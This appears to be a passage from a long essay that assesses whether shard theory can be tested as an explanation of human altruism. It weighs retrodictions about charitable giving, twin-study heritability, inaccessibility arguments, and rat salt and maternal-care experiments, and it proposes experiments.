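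The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger made a related point about shards in general. He thought the essay's model closely resembled AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. He described such a system as having three parts: one turns the input into an internal description, another chooses actions, and a third, the value head, learns from rewards to estimate how good a situation is. To him, shard theory seemed to replace the value head with a collection of shards. He doubted that this predicted anything that would not follow from saying that the value head is a neural network. If he is right, one could confirm that people learn by prediction and reinforcement without confirming that they have shards.

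The proponent who replied to the reader wanting an experiment also defended the theory's permissiveness. Shard theory does not exclude large classes of values, because people with suitable histories and beliefs could end up with many different arrangements of shards. The proponent argued that the theory should not exclude them, since people do seem to have a wide range of values. This defence is reasonable, because a theory can allow many outcomes and still be testable. Newton's mechanics allows comets to follow countless paths, yet astronomers can test it because a few sightings of a comet are enough to calculate where it should go next. A theory of values could likewise allow every kind of person and be testable, as long as it predicted which values each history leads to and researchers could find out a person's history.

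According to the same reply, the trouble with experiments is that a person's present shards depend sensitively on past reinforcement events, and even the effect of a reward can depend on what the person believes about why it came. This makes it very hard to predict what one child will do, but researchers can often test a theory on groups without knowing anyone's full history. Suppose that scores on a test of helpfulness have a standard deviation of 10 points because of differences that nobody recorded. Researchers assign 200 children at random to two nursery routines, 100 to each, and one routine rewards helping more often. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

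√(10²/100 + 10²/100) ≈ 1.4 points.

A real difference of 5 points between the group averages would stand out, even though the researchers couldn't explain a single child's score. The shard theorist would have to say in advance which group should score higher. Otherwise, if the averages were equal, a defender could say that the same routine had made some children kinder and others less kind.

### Defence by retrodiction

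When Filan asked Pope on AXRP in 2023 whether shard theory makes falsifiable predictions, Pope said this is difficult for human values because people differ so much. He said that most of what he would consider the theory's wins over other sources of intuition are retrodictions, but he did not think this excused adding "arbitrary epicycles", or ad hoc assumptions, to fit any possible observation. As an example, he cited the sunflower case, in which he and Turner had refused to add any.

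Pope is right that a retrodiction can be good evidence, but the two he mentioned have little to do with altruism. The first was that the best artificial neural networks of the time learned much as people do, mostly by prediction, with some reinforcement. He counted this as a success for the broader theory that values come from fairly simple reinforcement, and not necessarily for shard theory itself. It is also unclear how surprising the resemblance is, because computer scientists took some of their ideas about reinforcement from the psychology of animal learning. The second was that the values of language models vary greatly with context, which is evidence about people only if people resemble language models in this respect.

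Pope also gave no rule for telling an epicycle from a legitimate assumption. The smile detector is an epicycle on a strict reading, though a more generous reader could treat it as a hypothesis that should be tested. The difference would matter if the tests failed, because a theorist who then kept proposing replacements without independent evidence would be doing what Pope said nobody should do.

The reader with the sunflower objection also complained that Pope and Turner had chosen which habits to explain, had divided human behaviour up in their own way, and had not compared their explanations with others. The reader listed reasons a drowning child might move a person besides a shard that grew from children's smiles: concern for anything alive, seeing oneself in the child, concern for those who love the child, a sense of emergency, and fear of guilt or blame. Some of these could be shards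 too, but an explanation that mentions only smiles and face-to-face meetings may seem to succeed merely because nobody has compared it with the others.

Old facts can provide a fairer test. Someone who is not a shard theorist could collect twenty little-known findings about when people help one another and write a false version of each, with the result reversed. Shard theorists who did not know the findings would then have to pick the true version from each pair, using only the theory and a description of the people's likely histories. If they guessed, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting fifteen or more right. They would also need to beat a group that used common sense and another that used a theory of inborn sympathy, because all three groups could do well on easy questions. The sunflower case would have been a good item if Pope and Turner had not already known the answer.

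### What Turner conceded

Turner gave his frankest answer in a reply under Anthis's essay, *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch Question Theory and Insight*. Anthis had called shard theory a language more than a theory, and Turner agreed that the name "shard theory" may have been a mistake, partly for the reasons Anthis gave. He wrote that the work was not yet at the "precise predictions" phase, though he thought it made some informal predictions. He offered one, about an artificial agent in a maze.

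In the same discussion, Turner restated his question about human values as how genes, in a setting such as modern Western culture, reliably give people decision-influences that push them to act for the good of their family and friends. He called this question relatively well-defined and guaranteed to have an answer. It surely does, because most people come to care about their family and friends. But a theory of inborn sympathy is also a possible answer, so the guarantee doesn't support the explanation based on smiles and credit assignment in particular.

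Another critic complained that shard theory is not even a hypothesis, only a restatement of the common view that neural networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Turner replied that he had always taken the common view to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas the shard view, as he understands it, is about how interlocking heuristics gradually build up intelligence and the order in which they form. A claim about order gives critics something more definite to examine. In the juice pouch story, a reflex comes first and plans that use a world model come later. If altruism develops in the same way, children should do things that get smiles before they show concern for someone whose face they can't see. The reverse order would be hard to explain on this account, although a defender could still suggest an earlier reward of some other kind.

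Turner has said that he did not take the theory much further in writing because he got stuck and burned out before he could get past introductory material, and because he felt that some readers claimed to know the ideas already without seeming to understand them. Theoretical progress also came to seem less important to him while he had not confirmed his basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards for different situations, so he decided to look for results instead. On his website, TurnTrout, he describes how he and his team studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They each recorded predictions during the project to reduce "self-delusion from hindsight bias" and to notice when a result surprised them. The sunflower example lacked this discipline. But researchers do not have to reconstruct a network's history as they would a person's childhood, and the shard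 theorists have not recorded comparable predictions about how children come to care about others.

Pope also moved on to other subjects. In April 2025, the latest LessWrong post listed for Pope was a February 2024 essay about whether a certain kind of argument gives any reason to expect an AI catastrophe.

### Judging the claims one at a time

Leon Lang wrote a summary of shard theory while in a training programme for AI alignment researchers, and Turner commented on an early version. Lang had noticed that he and others kept asking what shard theory predicts and whether they agreed with it. He came to think these questions were confused, because shard theory is a collection of related claims that people should assess separately.

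Lang tentatively accepted shard theory's claim that people learn most of their complex values during their lives. One argument for this is that we value things that did not exist when our ancestors evolved, such as photographs of our own past. Lang added that he was not a neuroscientist, and that evolution might have given the brain many "hacks" that affect what it learns. He thought the claim about what shards are was closer to a definition. It seemed to him to name some of the computations of an artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning without predicting anything about them. The claim does lead to falsifiable predictions about people, because nobody knows for certain that people learn the way such agents do. He was unsure about the more detailed claims, such as the claim that shards combine to pursue coherent plans.

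Lang did not apply his method to altruism specifically, but it is easy to do so. The table below separates five claims that Pope and Turner make or rely on in their account.

| Claim | What would count against it | What would remain if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| The brain learns by reinforcement | Rewards make no difference to later acts | Nothing of the account |
| People learn most of their values | Many complex values appear without suitable reinforcement | Altruism might still be one of the learned values |
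| Smiles reward young children | Babies do not repeat acts that smiles follow | The account with a different reward |
| Reward for helping leads to concern for the other person | People stop helping once it no longer brings a reward | An explanation of reward-seeking, not of altruism |
| Inborn sympathy is not needed | Children come to care without any reward that could have taught them to | At most, a partial explanation of altruism |

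Separating the claims helps us avoid mistaking evidence for one as evidence for another. Evidence that babies like smiles would confirm the third claim but leave the fourth unresolved. Separating them also shows how much we must believe to accept the whole account. If the five claims were independent and each had a probability of 0.8, the probability that all were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

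Lang's method also has the weakness that when one claim fails, a defender can discard it and say that shard theory never depended on it. It works only if people say before a study which claim it tests, and then accept the consequences listed in the last column. For altruism, the fourth and fifth claims matter most. Turner's and Pope's replies do little to defend either, because someone could agree with them about sunflowers, chihuahuas and the brain's use of reinforcement and still think that people are born with sympathy.

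## Whether the known facts about adult giving support the theory

Pope and Turner's main evidence for their account of altruism consists of three retrodictions about adults. People help a drowning child nearby more readily than a distant one, they favour members of their own group, and they give little more as the number of people in need grows, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. Each pattern supports shard theory only if it is real and more likely under shard theory than under rival explanations.

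### How the theory yields the three facts

All three derivations start from the claim that reward mostly strengthened helping in face-to-face meetings with one person at a time. The formula for the four children can illustrate the drowning child example. Suppose a man's history gives helping children a total reward of 10. Seeing a child drowning in a pond has a similarity of 0.9 to the rewarded occasions, and reading a charity's letter about a child abroad has a similarity of 0.2. His tendency to help is then 9 at the pond and 2 when he reads the letter. If his wish to avoid losing the price of a pair of shoes has a strength of 5, he rescues the child in the pond but doesn't donate to the charity.

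Pope and Turner mention the ingroup only in passing, but a preference for helping it is easy to derive from their theory. The people who smile when a child helps them are mostly relatives, classmates and neighbours. They tend to share her language and customs, so a stranger who also shares these is more like the people she was rewarded for helping than a foreigner is.

Pope and Turner suggest that the amount people will pay to protect children grows perhaps with the logarithm of the number at risk, so going from 10 children to 100 would add no more than going from 1 to 10. They think this is because the relevant shard formed in one-to-one meetings, which did not train it to affect decisions ten times as strongly when ten times as many children are at risk. They doubt that an inability to multiply is the cause.

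### Distance and what comes with it

A child in front of us differs from a child abroad in more than distance. We see her instead of reading about her, she probably belongs to our own community, and we can be fairly sure that our help will reach her. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann separated these differences in five experiments published in 2013. When the other differences were held constant, distance did not affect how strongly participants thought someone was obliged to help a stranger in need. Nagel and Waldmann supported this result with Bayesian statistics, which can provide evidence that there is no difference, rather than merely fail to find one.

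Most people would presumably still do more for the child in the pond, but distance itself may not be the reason. That would fit shard theory, because Pope and Turner define context by what the person perceives or thinks, so distance matters only if it changes those. A shard theorist could have predicted that distance would make no difference once people had the same information about the victim.

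A shard theorist could also have predicted the opposite. Nearly all the helping that reward strengthened took place within a few steps of the other person, and someone who reads that a child is 5,000 miles away does represent that distance. This makes the situation less like the rewarded ones, so the sense of obligation should be weaker. The theory permits both predictions because it has no rule for judging how similar two situations are. An account based on personal responsibility is clearer, because it holds that if someone is equally able to help a nearby child or a distant one, and nobody else can, the duty is the same at any distance.

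The experiments measured judgments of obligation, and people don't always do what they think they should. A study of actual help might still find an effect of distance.

### A name and a photograph

If seeing a child strengthens concern for her, a photograph and a name should have some of the same effect. Pope and Turner don't make this argument, but it follows from their premises about as directly as their explanation of the drowning child does. It also matches the identifiable victim effect, the well-known claim that people do more for a particular victim than for anonymous or statistical ones. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that an appeal with a photograph of Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, raised considerably more money than one with figures about how many people needed help. Adding the figures to Rokia's story reduced donations.

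Later work has made the effect look much smaller. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results from 13 articles and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying victims and helping them (95 per cent confidence interval .003 to .10). This accounts for 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping. The average correlation was .10 in studies that identified a single victim and −.09 in studies that identified a group. Whether a study showed a picture made no significant difference, which is a problem for an explanation that starts from faces.

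Even .05 may be too high. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same results and found signs that studies without an effect had tended to go unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated the correlation at .002, and the data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. When they repeated the study by Small and colleagues, identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, with an upper bound of 0.3 per cent. However, their participants only said what they would give, while the original participants gave real money.

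Another replication attempt failed. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israeli students about paying to treat one sick child or eight, described with or without names, ages and pictures, and found that identifying the victim mattered mainly when there was only one. When researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, neither the number of children nor identification made a clear difference. The participants could offer at most $5 of imaginary money, and in one condition over a third offered all of it, so the measure may have hidden a real difference.

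Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, reported an identification effect that involves no face. Participants were more willing to compensate people who lost money if the losers had already been chosen than if they were about to be chosen, though they learned nothing personal about the losers in either case. A shard that formed around smiling children has nothing familiar to respond to here. A defender could answer that every past act of help had a definite recipient, so a loser who has already been chosen is more like the people in those events. That may be right, but the defender is again choosing the relevant similarity after the result is known.

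### The number in need

Studies of how the number of people in need affects giving have produced conflicting results. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims receive less help, a pattern known as compassion fade. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) found the opposite in real donations on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. According to a summary by ERNOP (2025), a European network of philanthropy researchers, each additional beneficiary increased the number of donations by about 1 per cent and the total amount by about $25, but giving peaked at six people. An appeal for six people would thus attract about 5 per cent more donations than an appeal for one, rather than the six times as many expected if giving were proportional to need.

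Giving fell with the number of victims in the meta-analysis, rose slightly up to six on GoFundMe, and stayed roughly flat in the American replication. All three patterns are compatible with shard theory, because Pope and Turner derive only that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people, which leaves almost every other pattern possible. The suggestion that concern grows logarithmically would rule out much more, but nothing in their account of shards implies a logarithm.

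Donors also respond differently when they see several appeals instead of one. Meier points out that earlier experiments reversed compassion fade by showing people appeals for groups of different sizes side by side. ERNOP advises charities that a single beneficiary works better when donors see only one request. A donor's childhood is the same in both cases, so a shard theorist would have to say that comparing appeals activates something else, such as a shard for fairness. An explanation based on attention is simpler. People may overlook a number on its own but notice it when they can compare it with another.

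Unit asking provides further evidence about attention. A fundraiser using this technique first asks what someone would give to help one person, then what they would give to help many. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) examines the technique, and Christopher Hsee and colleagues reported in 2013 that the extra question raised donations. The increase suggests that people can take numbers into account when prompted. Shard theorists could reply that a question about one child activates the child-shard more strongly than a question about a crowd, and that donors then use ordinary arithmetic to scale up their first answer.

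People are also insensitive to numbers when no human victims are involved. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Rewarding one-to-one meetings with children are supposed to explain a similar pattern in how people respond to them, but hardly anyone has had such meetings with migrating birds. A general difficulty in responding to large numbers would account for both patterns. *Compassion Fade* found that feeling and giving were greatest for a single child, and likewise concludes that our capacity for sympathy is limited.

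Some of the insensitivity may need no psychological explanation. A gift of $20 buys about the same amount of help whether ten children need it or ten thousand do. A donor who cares equally about every child therefore has little reason to give more to the larger disaster, unless a larger gift would save more children there.

### One's own group

The evidence for favouritism towards one's own group is stronger. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated a 2011 study of biases in charity, this time with 1,403 participants, and again found that people preferred to help their own group (d = 0.52, usually called a medium effect). In the American replication with the sick children, participants also offered less for children described as Russian than for children described as American (d = 0.24).

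But rival theories also predict this. Pope and Turner contrast their view with the idea that humans evolved in small groups, helped their neighbours and distrusted outsiders, who were often hostile. They think their view is simpler because it doesn't require genes to specify a complicated bias. That would be an advantage if the two explanations fitted the facts equally well, but experiments by Henri Tajfel around 1970 seem to fit the evolutionary story better. He told schoolboys in Bristol that he had divided them into groups, in one version by their taste in paintings. The boys did not know who else was in their group, but when they divided money between anonymous boys, they tended to favour their own group.

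Nobody had rewarded these boys for helping people who liked Paul Klee. A shard theorist could say that the new groups resembled teams and school classes where the boys had often been rewarded for loyalty. To check this, a researcher would have to test whether children with little experience of teams show less favouritism. If people have an evolved readiness to take sides, these children should show nearly as much.

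Personal responsibility could also explain the preference. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an overview of research on partiality, notes that people tend to feel more responsible for those close to them in various ways. Arvid Erlandsson and colleagues concluded in 2015 that perceived responsibility accounts for the ingroup effect, emotional reactions for the identifiable victim effect, and the perceived impact of helping for a third effect. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes a 1997 example in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. If one shard produced all these effects, we would expect them to have more in common. Several shards could produce them separately, but then shard theory could no longer explain them all by a single history of face-to-face rewards.

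### What the rival explanations predict

Pope and Turner also apply their method to Milgram's obedience experiments, which raise the same problem. When the supposed victim was in another room, nearly two-thirds of participants gave the highest shock. The share fell to 40 per cent when he was in the same room and to 30 per cent when the participant had to press his hand onto a metal plate. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end. These results fit shard theory well. If people learned both deference and reluctance to hurt others mostly from people who were physically present, bringing the victim closer or sending the experimenter away should reduce obedience. But inborn sympathy and deference could also respond more strongly to people in the room, and it is easier to disobey someone who can't see what you are doing. The variations changed the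 situation but not the participants' histories, so they provide little evidence of where the motives came from.

The table compares what the explanations imply for several cases. The entries are reasonable interpretations, since none of the explanations is precise enough to settle every case.

| Case | Shard theory | Evolved small-group psychology | Limited attention | Personal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
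| A child drowning nearby, compared with one in a charity's letter | More help | More help | More help | More help |
| Eight victims instead of one | Less than eight times the help | Less than eight times the help | Little more help, or less | Depends on who else can help |
| A group invented that day | Favouritism only if it resembles earlier groups | Favouritism | No favouritism | Favouritism if members feel responsible for each other |
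| A donor whose past rewards came from helping remotely | More concern for distant people | Little change | Little change | More concern only if the donor feels more able or more obliged to help |

The facts that Pope and Turner cite, shown in the first two rows, barely help distinguish between the explanations. The last row is more helpful because it concerns a difference in reinforcement history.

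### When an expected effect is missing

If finding an effect that shard theory retrodicts would support the theory, finding no effect must count against it. Suppose someone thinks shard theory and a rival are equally likely, and gives the identifiable victim effect a probability of 0.8 under shard theory and 0.6 under the rival. Finding the effect would raise the probability of shard theory from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. Finding no effect would lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33.

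The weak results on identified victims should therefore count somewhat against shard theory, though less than in this example, because Pope and Turner never claimed the effect and a photograph is a poor substitute for a child in the room. But a defender who gives the second reason should apply it to later studies too. If a photograph adds almost nothing to a written appeal, then it isn't evidence for shard theory when a later charity raises more money with photographs.

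The results on how giving changes with the number of victims don't count against shard theory, because the theory doesn't specify a curve. For the same reason, they would have given it little support even if they had all agreed. Scope insensitivity can support the theory only if its proponents commit to a curve. If Pope and Turner held to a logarithmic one, for instance, a reliable fall in giving from one victim to eight would contradict them.

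Looking for an effect of people's histories doesn't test shard theory if every history leads to the same prediction. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Paradox of Our Collapsing Compassion*, people who have lived through tragedy feel more responsible for relieving the suffering of others. It suggests that this is either because someone relieved their own suffering or because nobody did. Both explanations are believable, but a shard theorist who accepted both would make the same prediction whether or not a person had been helped.

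### People who learned to help at a distance

Shard theory implies that people whose helping was rewarded remotely care more about distant people than those whose helping was rewarded face to face. Comparing existing volunteers wouldn't test this fairly, because people who already care about strangers abroad may choose remote work. Researchers would have to randomly assign volunteers to each kind of experience.

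Researchers could ask 400 teenagers to tutor younger children for a year, half of them in person and half by text with pupils in another country. Within each half, 100 randomly chosen tutors would regularly receive thanks from smiling pupils, in person or by short video, and the others would not. All the tutors would see their pupils' test results, because remote tutors might become more generous simply from learning that remote help works. The John Templeton Foundation reports that the psychologists Daniel Lim and David DeSteno found that compassion fade disappeared when people were convinced that their help would make a difference.

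A year later, someone with no visible connection to the tutoring would give every tutor a written appeal for unfamiliar children abroad, and the researchers would score the response. Shard theory predicts that thanks will increase concern for these children more among the remote tutors than among those who taught in person. If gratitude simply makes people kinder, or if concern depends only on attention and responsibility at the time of the appeal, the increase should be about the same for remote and in-person tutors. With 100 tutors in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 10 points in the scores, the standard error of the difference between the two increases is √(4 × 10²/100) = 2 points. Shard theorists would need to predict a difference of around 6 points or more for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it.

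## Whether the inheritance of values refutes the theory

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued in October 2022 that behaviour genetics had already contradicted important parts of shard theory. He thus treated the theory as falsifiable, unlike the critics who say that nothing could count against it. Behaviour genetics studies how far differences in people's genes account for differences in what they do, want and believe. If genes account for much of the difference between a generous adult and a mean one, an explanation based on rewarding encounters may look doubtful.

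Miller called shard theory a relatively "blank slate" account of values. He acknowledged that no credible theory takes the mind to be completely blank at birth, and that Pope and Turner allow for inborn reward circuitry. But he read them as saying that this circuitry is much the same in everyone, so differences in values come from family, culture and other experience. Against this, he cited evidence that moral intuitions, sensitivity to injustice, religiousness and political outlook are all heritable, with a heritability of about 40 per cent for political values. Human traits in general are also heritable. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 publications on twins and found an average heritability of 49 per cent across 17,804 traits.

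Miller's other main argument was that the heritability of many traits rises as children grow up, whereas it should fall if genes set up the brain before birth and learning then takes over. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. The heritability of prosocial behaviour, such as sharing and comforting, also rises in early childhood. Miller thought that a revised shard theory might survive these findings, though he had no idea yet what it would look like.

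### Why genes might be unable to find a concept

Pope and Turner limit the role of genes because of information inaccessibility. Turner's argument for it starts with an analogy. Engineers who want an artificial network to value trees can expect it to learn a concept of a tree. But before training, nobody knows which connections will store that concept or in what form, so nobody can write a program in advance that will find it and attach a goal to it.

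The same obstacle applies to genes, because they are fixed before the brain has learned anything. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person, and a concept such as death or family may involve different cells in every brain. Turner inferred that genes cannot build a circuit that activates when and only when someone thinks about death, or one that detects the belief that someone else has higher status. Complex values would then have to develop from what genes can build, such as detectors for simple sights and tastes and the general machinery of learning.

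Miller objected that this argument would also rule out bodily organs, since no animal could have evolved a heart, a spine or a retina if genes could produce only what they could "scan". Genes don't need to inspect a finished organ to build one. Complicated organs evolve because variants that happen to build a slightly better organ spread through the population.

This is right about evolution, but Turner's claim is about development. A fear of death, unlike a growing heart, has to connect to something whose position depends on what the individual has learned. One of Miller's readers gave the blink reflex as a contrast. Babies have it at birth, so a fixed recipe can build its circuit, but they have no fear of death in the abstract, and any recipe for that fear must work through what they learn later. Pope compared inaccessibility to the laws of chemistry, which limit how cells can work without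 implying that they don't.

One of Miller's own examples illustrates Pope and Turner's view. He listed antibodies, the proteins that bind to germs, among the things that evolution could not have designed if Turner were right. But genes set up a process that produces a huge variety of antibodies, largely at random, and then multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit an invader, so the genes need no separate design for every germ an animal may meet. Shard theory proposes something similar for values.

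Still, inaccessibility rules out less than Turner first thought. Another reader pointed out that genes could pick out a concept by example. A brain might contain a few crude templates of a tree and, once mature, search for the cells that respond most strongly when something matches a template. Ducklings seem to do something like this when they follow the first suitable moving object they see, usually their mother, and then learn to recognize her in particular.

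In 2022, Turner put the chance that genes can access each of several interesting mental events below 10 per cent. In October 2024, he raised the figure to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks that confines some of what they learn to a chosen part of the network. If genes do something similar, some concepts will form in roughly predictable places. At 30 per cent, inaccessibility is a much weaker argument against inborn social motives.

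Pope also argued from the size of the genome. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits of information, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so genes cannot specify the wiring connection by connection. But a reader replied that a short program can generate far more data than it contains. The calculation makes it implausible that the genome encodes a list of everything people value, but a circuit for sympathy might need only a tiny part of the genome.

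### Heritable without being hard-wired

Pope was surprised that Miller took shard theory to be a blank-slate theory. He said he had not studied behaviour genetics much, but he roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in any given trait, including values. He saw the theory as mostly about how genes influence values. He thought it did not strongly predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism.

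Turner had already given an example in reply to a similar objection. Mathematical skill seems to be heritable, but our distant ancestors did no algebra, so a built-in circuit for it is unlikely to have evolved. Genes might instead affect how well learning works in the regions that usually end up handling mathematics, or how the cells there are first connected. Another reader mentioned an even less direct route: playing basketball is probably heritable, perhaps mostly because height is.

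Genes could affect concern for others in similar ways. They might make smiles more rewarding for one child than for another, or make one child pay more attention to faces. Pope mentioned the domestication of foxes as evidence that inborn rewards vary. Breeders in the Soviet Union selected the tamest foxes in each generation and eventually had animals that sought out human company. Pope reasoned that this selection could only have worked if the foxes' reward circuitry varied. This is plausible, though some of the foxes may simply have been less fearful.

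Experience can depend on genes. A cheerful baby gets more smiles than an irritable one, and if cheerfulness is heritable, so is part of the baby's reinforcement history. A twin study would count any resulting difference in kindness as genetic, even if the child had become kind entirely through learning.

Miller also cited brain research that found genetic influence throughout the cortex, both on how its regions connect and on the insulation around nerve fibres. He thought this contradicted the assumption that the cortex starts out largely random. Pope replied that a random starting point can still depend on genes, just as different methods of randomly setting an artificial neural network's initial connection strengths produce different local structures. This is a fair answer, but it means that heritable brain structure alone cannot refute the assumption. To refute it, researchers would have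 to find that genes determine what a particular circuit in the cortex does, such as recognizing a dog.

### What twins show about concern for others

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike, the method attributes the extra resemblance to their genes. In the simplest version,

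heritability = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

shared environment = 2 × r_fraternal − r_identical

where each r is the correlation between twins of that kind. "Shared environment" means whatever makes children in the same family alike apart from their genes. The remaining variation comes from experiences that the twins do not share and from errors of measurement.

Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin applied this method to prosocial behaviour in a British study of 9,424 twin pairs, published in 2006. Parents rated their twins at the ages of two, three, four and seven. Between two and seven, heritability rose from .32 to .61, while the effect of shared environment fell from .47 to .03. By the formulas above, these figures correspond to correlations that fell from .79 to .64 for identical twins and from .63 to about .34 for fraternal twins. A parent who rates both twins may exaggerate how alike or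 how different they are, but teachers' ratings at age seven gave largely the same result.

In 2008, Knafo, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues reported a study based on observation instead of ratings. Mothers and examiners pretended to be hurt in front of 409 pairs of twins, and the researchers recorded how the children reacted between the ages of 14 and 36 months. Genetic effects on empathy again grew with age, and shared environmental effects shrank. Children who showed more empathy also tended to help more, and this link was mainly due to environmental effects. That would make sense if children learn from experience how to act on their concern, but it doesn't show where the concern came from.

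In 2020, Lior Abramson and colleagues combined the twin studies of empathy and estimated that emotional empathy (sharing and responding to others' feelings) is about 48 per cent heritable and cognitive empathy (understanding those feelings) about 27 per cent. Estimates from DNA are lower. In 2018, Varun Warrier and colleagues analysed the genomes of 46,861 customers of the testing company 23andMe who had completed an empathy questionnaire. Common genetic variants accounted for about 11 per cent of the differences in their scores, and no single variant passed the study's threshold for significance. Such studies miss rare variants, but twin estimates may also be too high, because people may treat identical twins more similarly than fraternal ones.

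Even a perfect estimate of heritability would not show how a trait develops. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people who are missing a foot lost it through accident or illness. The number of feet a person has therefore has a heritability close to zero, even though genes direct their growth. Twin studies explain why some children are kinder than others, whereas Pope and Turner mainly want to explain why most children come to care about anyone at all.

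### Why learning can make heritability rise

Pope rejected Miller's inference about age because inborn reward acts throughout life. On AXRP, he said it would be absurd for an organism's reward circuitry to start working only after childhood. He also pointed out that an untrained artificial agent acts at random whatever its reward function, and that its behaviour comes to depend on the reward function as training proceeds. Byrnes gave the example of a girl whose inborn rewards incline her towards authoritarian ideas. She won't hold them as a child if she hasn't heard them, but by adulthood she probably has, and her genes then make a difference.

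A simple model supports Pope. Say that every rewarded act of helping strengthens a child's tendency to help by an amount that depends on her genes, plus or minus some luck. After n such acts, the genetic differences between children have grown in proportion to n. The differences due to luck have grown only in proportion to √n, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If G is the variance of the genetic amount and L the variance of the luck in a single act, then

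heritability = n²G / (n²G + nL) = n / (n + L/G).

If L is 100 times G, heritability is 0.2 after 25 acts, 0.5 after 100 and 0.8 after 400. So learning alone can produce the rise in heritability that Miller took as evidence against the theory.

The small effect of shared environment is harder to explain. Some parents presumably smile whenever a child helps, and others hardly notice. A constant difference like this adds up in proportion to n, as the genetic difference does, so it should not fade as children get older. Yet in Knafo and Plomin's study, the effect of shared environment had almost disappeared by age seven. Miller also mentioned that families have little influence on many values, which is a better objection than his argument about age.

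Shard theorists could reply that nearly all parents reward kindness about equally, that most of the smiles that reward it come from friends and teachers, or that the same smile strengthens different thoughts in two siblings. Researchers could test the first reply by recording how parents respond when their children help. Adoptive families would be best, because the parents and children do not share genes that might make both of them kind. If the parents differed widely and the children of the more responsive ones became no more caring, that would count against the claim that rewarding help leads to concern.

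### Rats that suddenly want salt

A reader of Pope and Turner's essay raised two cases in which animals seem to want something without a suitable history of reward. One was an experiment that the neuroscientists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013. Steve Byrnes, whose work on the brain strongly influenced shard theory, had discussed it in an essay he has since marked as containing "lots of mistakes and confusions". The experiment's basic result does not depend on his interpretation.

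The rats had never been short of salt. Whenever a certain lever appeared in their cage, a device squirted intensely salty water into their mouths, and they learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies lose salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly and sniffed and nibbled at it, although they had not tasted salt since becoming short of it.

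The lever had only led to something unpleasant, so if the rats' wants came entirely from their reinforcement history, they should have kept avoiding it. A reply defending shard theory conceded that "hardcoded" explanations predict both of the reader's cases more strongly, and that a version of the theory with only reinforcement and predictive learning "loses points" on them.

Byrnes's idea of learned predictors offers an answer to this objection. On this view, genes determine which bodily sensation a part of the brain must predict, such as the taste of salt, and experience teaches it which events precede that sensation. The rat learns that the lever is followed by salt. An inborn circuit then makes the expected taste repellent or attractive depending on how much salt the body has. When the body runs short of salt, the lever becomes attractive at once, with no new reward. In his answer to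 Miller, Pope said that these predictors give the genome "pointers" to parts of the learned world model.

Learned pointers explain the rats' behavior well without requiring genes to locate the concept of a lever. But they make shard theory less distinctive. If an inborn circuit can change what a rat wants through a learned expectation of salt, another circuit might make a person want to help through a learned expectation of someone's distress. That would be an innate social drive that information inaccessibility does not rule out.

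### Mothers and newborns

The other case was maternal care. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups and sometimes attack them, but a first-time mother licks her pups and gathers them together soon after they are born. Hormones are an important part of the explanation. In 1972, Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt reported that when they transfused blood from new mothers into virgin females, the virgins began to care for pups after about 15 hours on average. Without the transfusion, virgins usually need several days of contact with pups before they begin to care for them.

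The reader suggested that pregnancy might change the reward circuitry so that simple contact with pups becomes highly rewarding, and that the mother then learns more complex care. This could explain how her care improves, and perhaps why virgins start caring for pups after a few days. It does not explain the first lick, which happens before any pup has rewarded her for licking it. A defender could call that lick a reflex and say that only the later care is a value. In that case, genes supply more ready-made social behaviour than a smile detector and a tendency to look at large eyes.

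It is uncertain how far this applies to people. Most women have seen others look after babies before having their own, and their affection often takes time to develop. Kay Robson and Ramesh Kumar reported in 1980 that about 40 per cent of first-time mothers recalled feeling mainly indifferent when they first held their baby. Most had become fond of the baby within a week. A shard could perhaps form that quickly through hundreds of rewarding moments, but hormones could also produce affection over a week. The rat findings are therefore better evidence against the idea that all mammalian motives develop from reward than against Pope and Turner's account of human altruism.

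### What genetics could still refute

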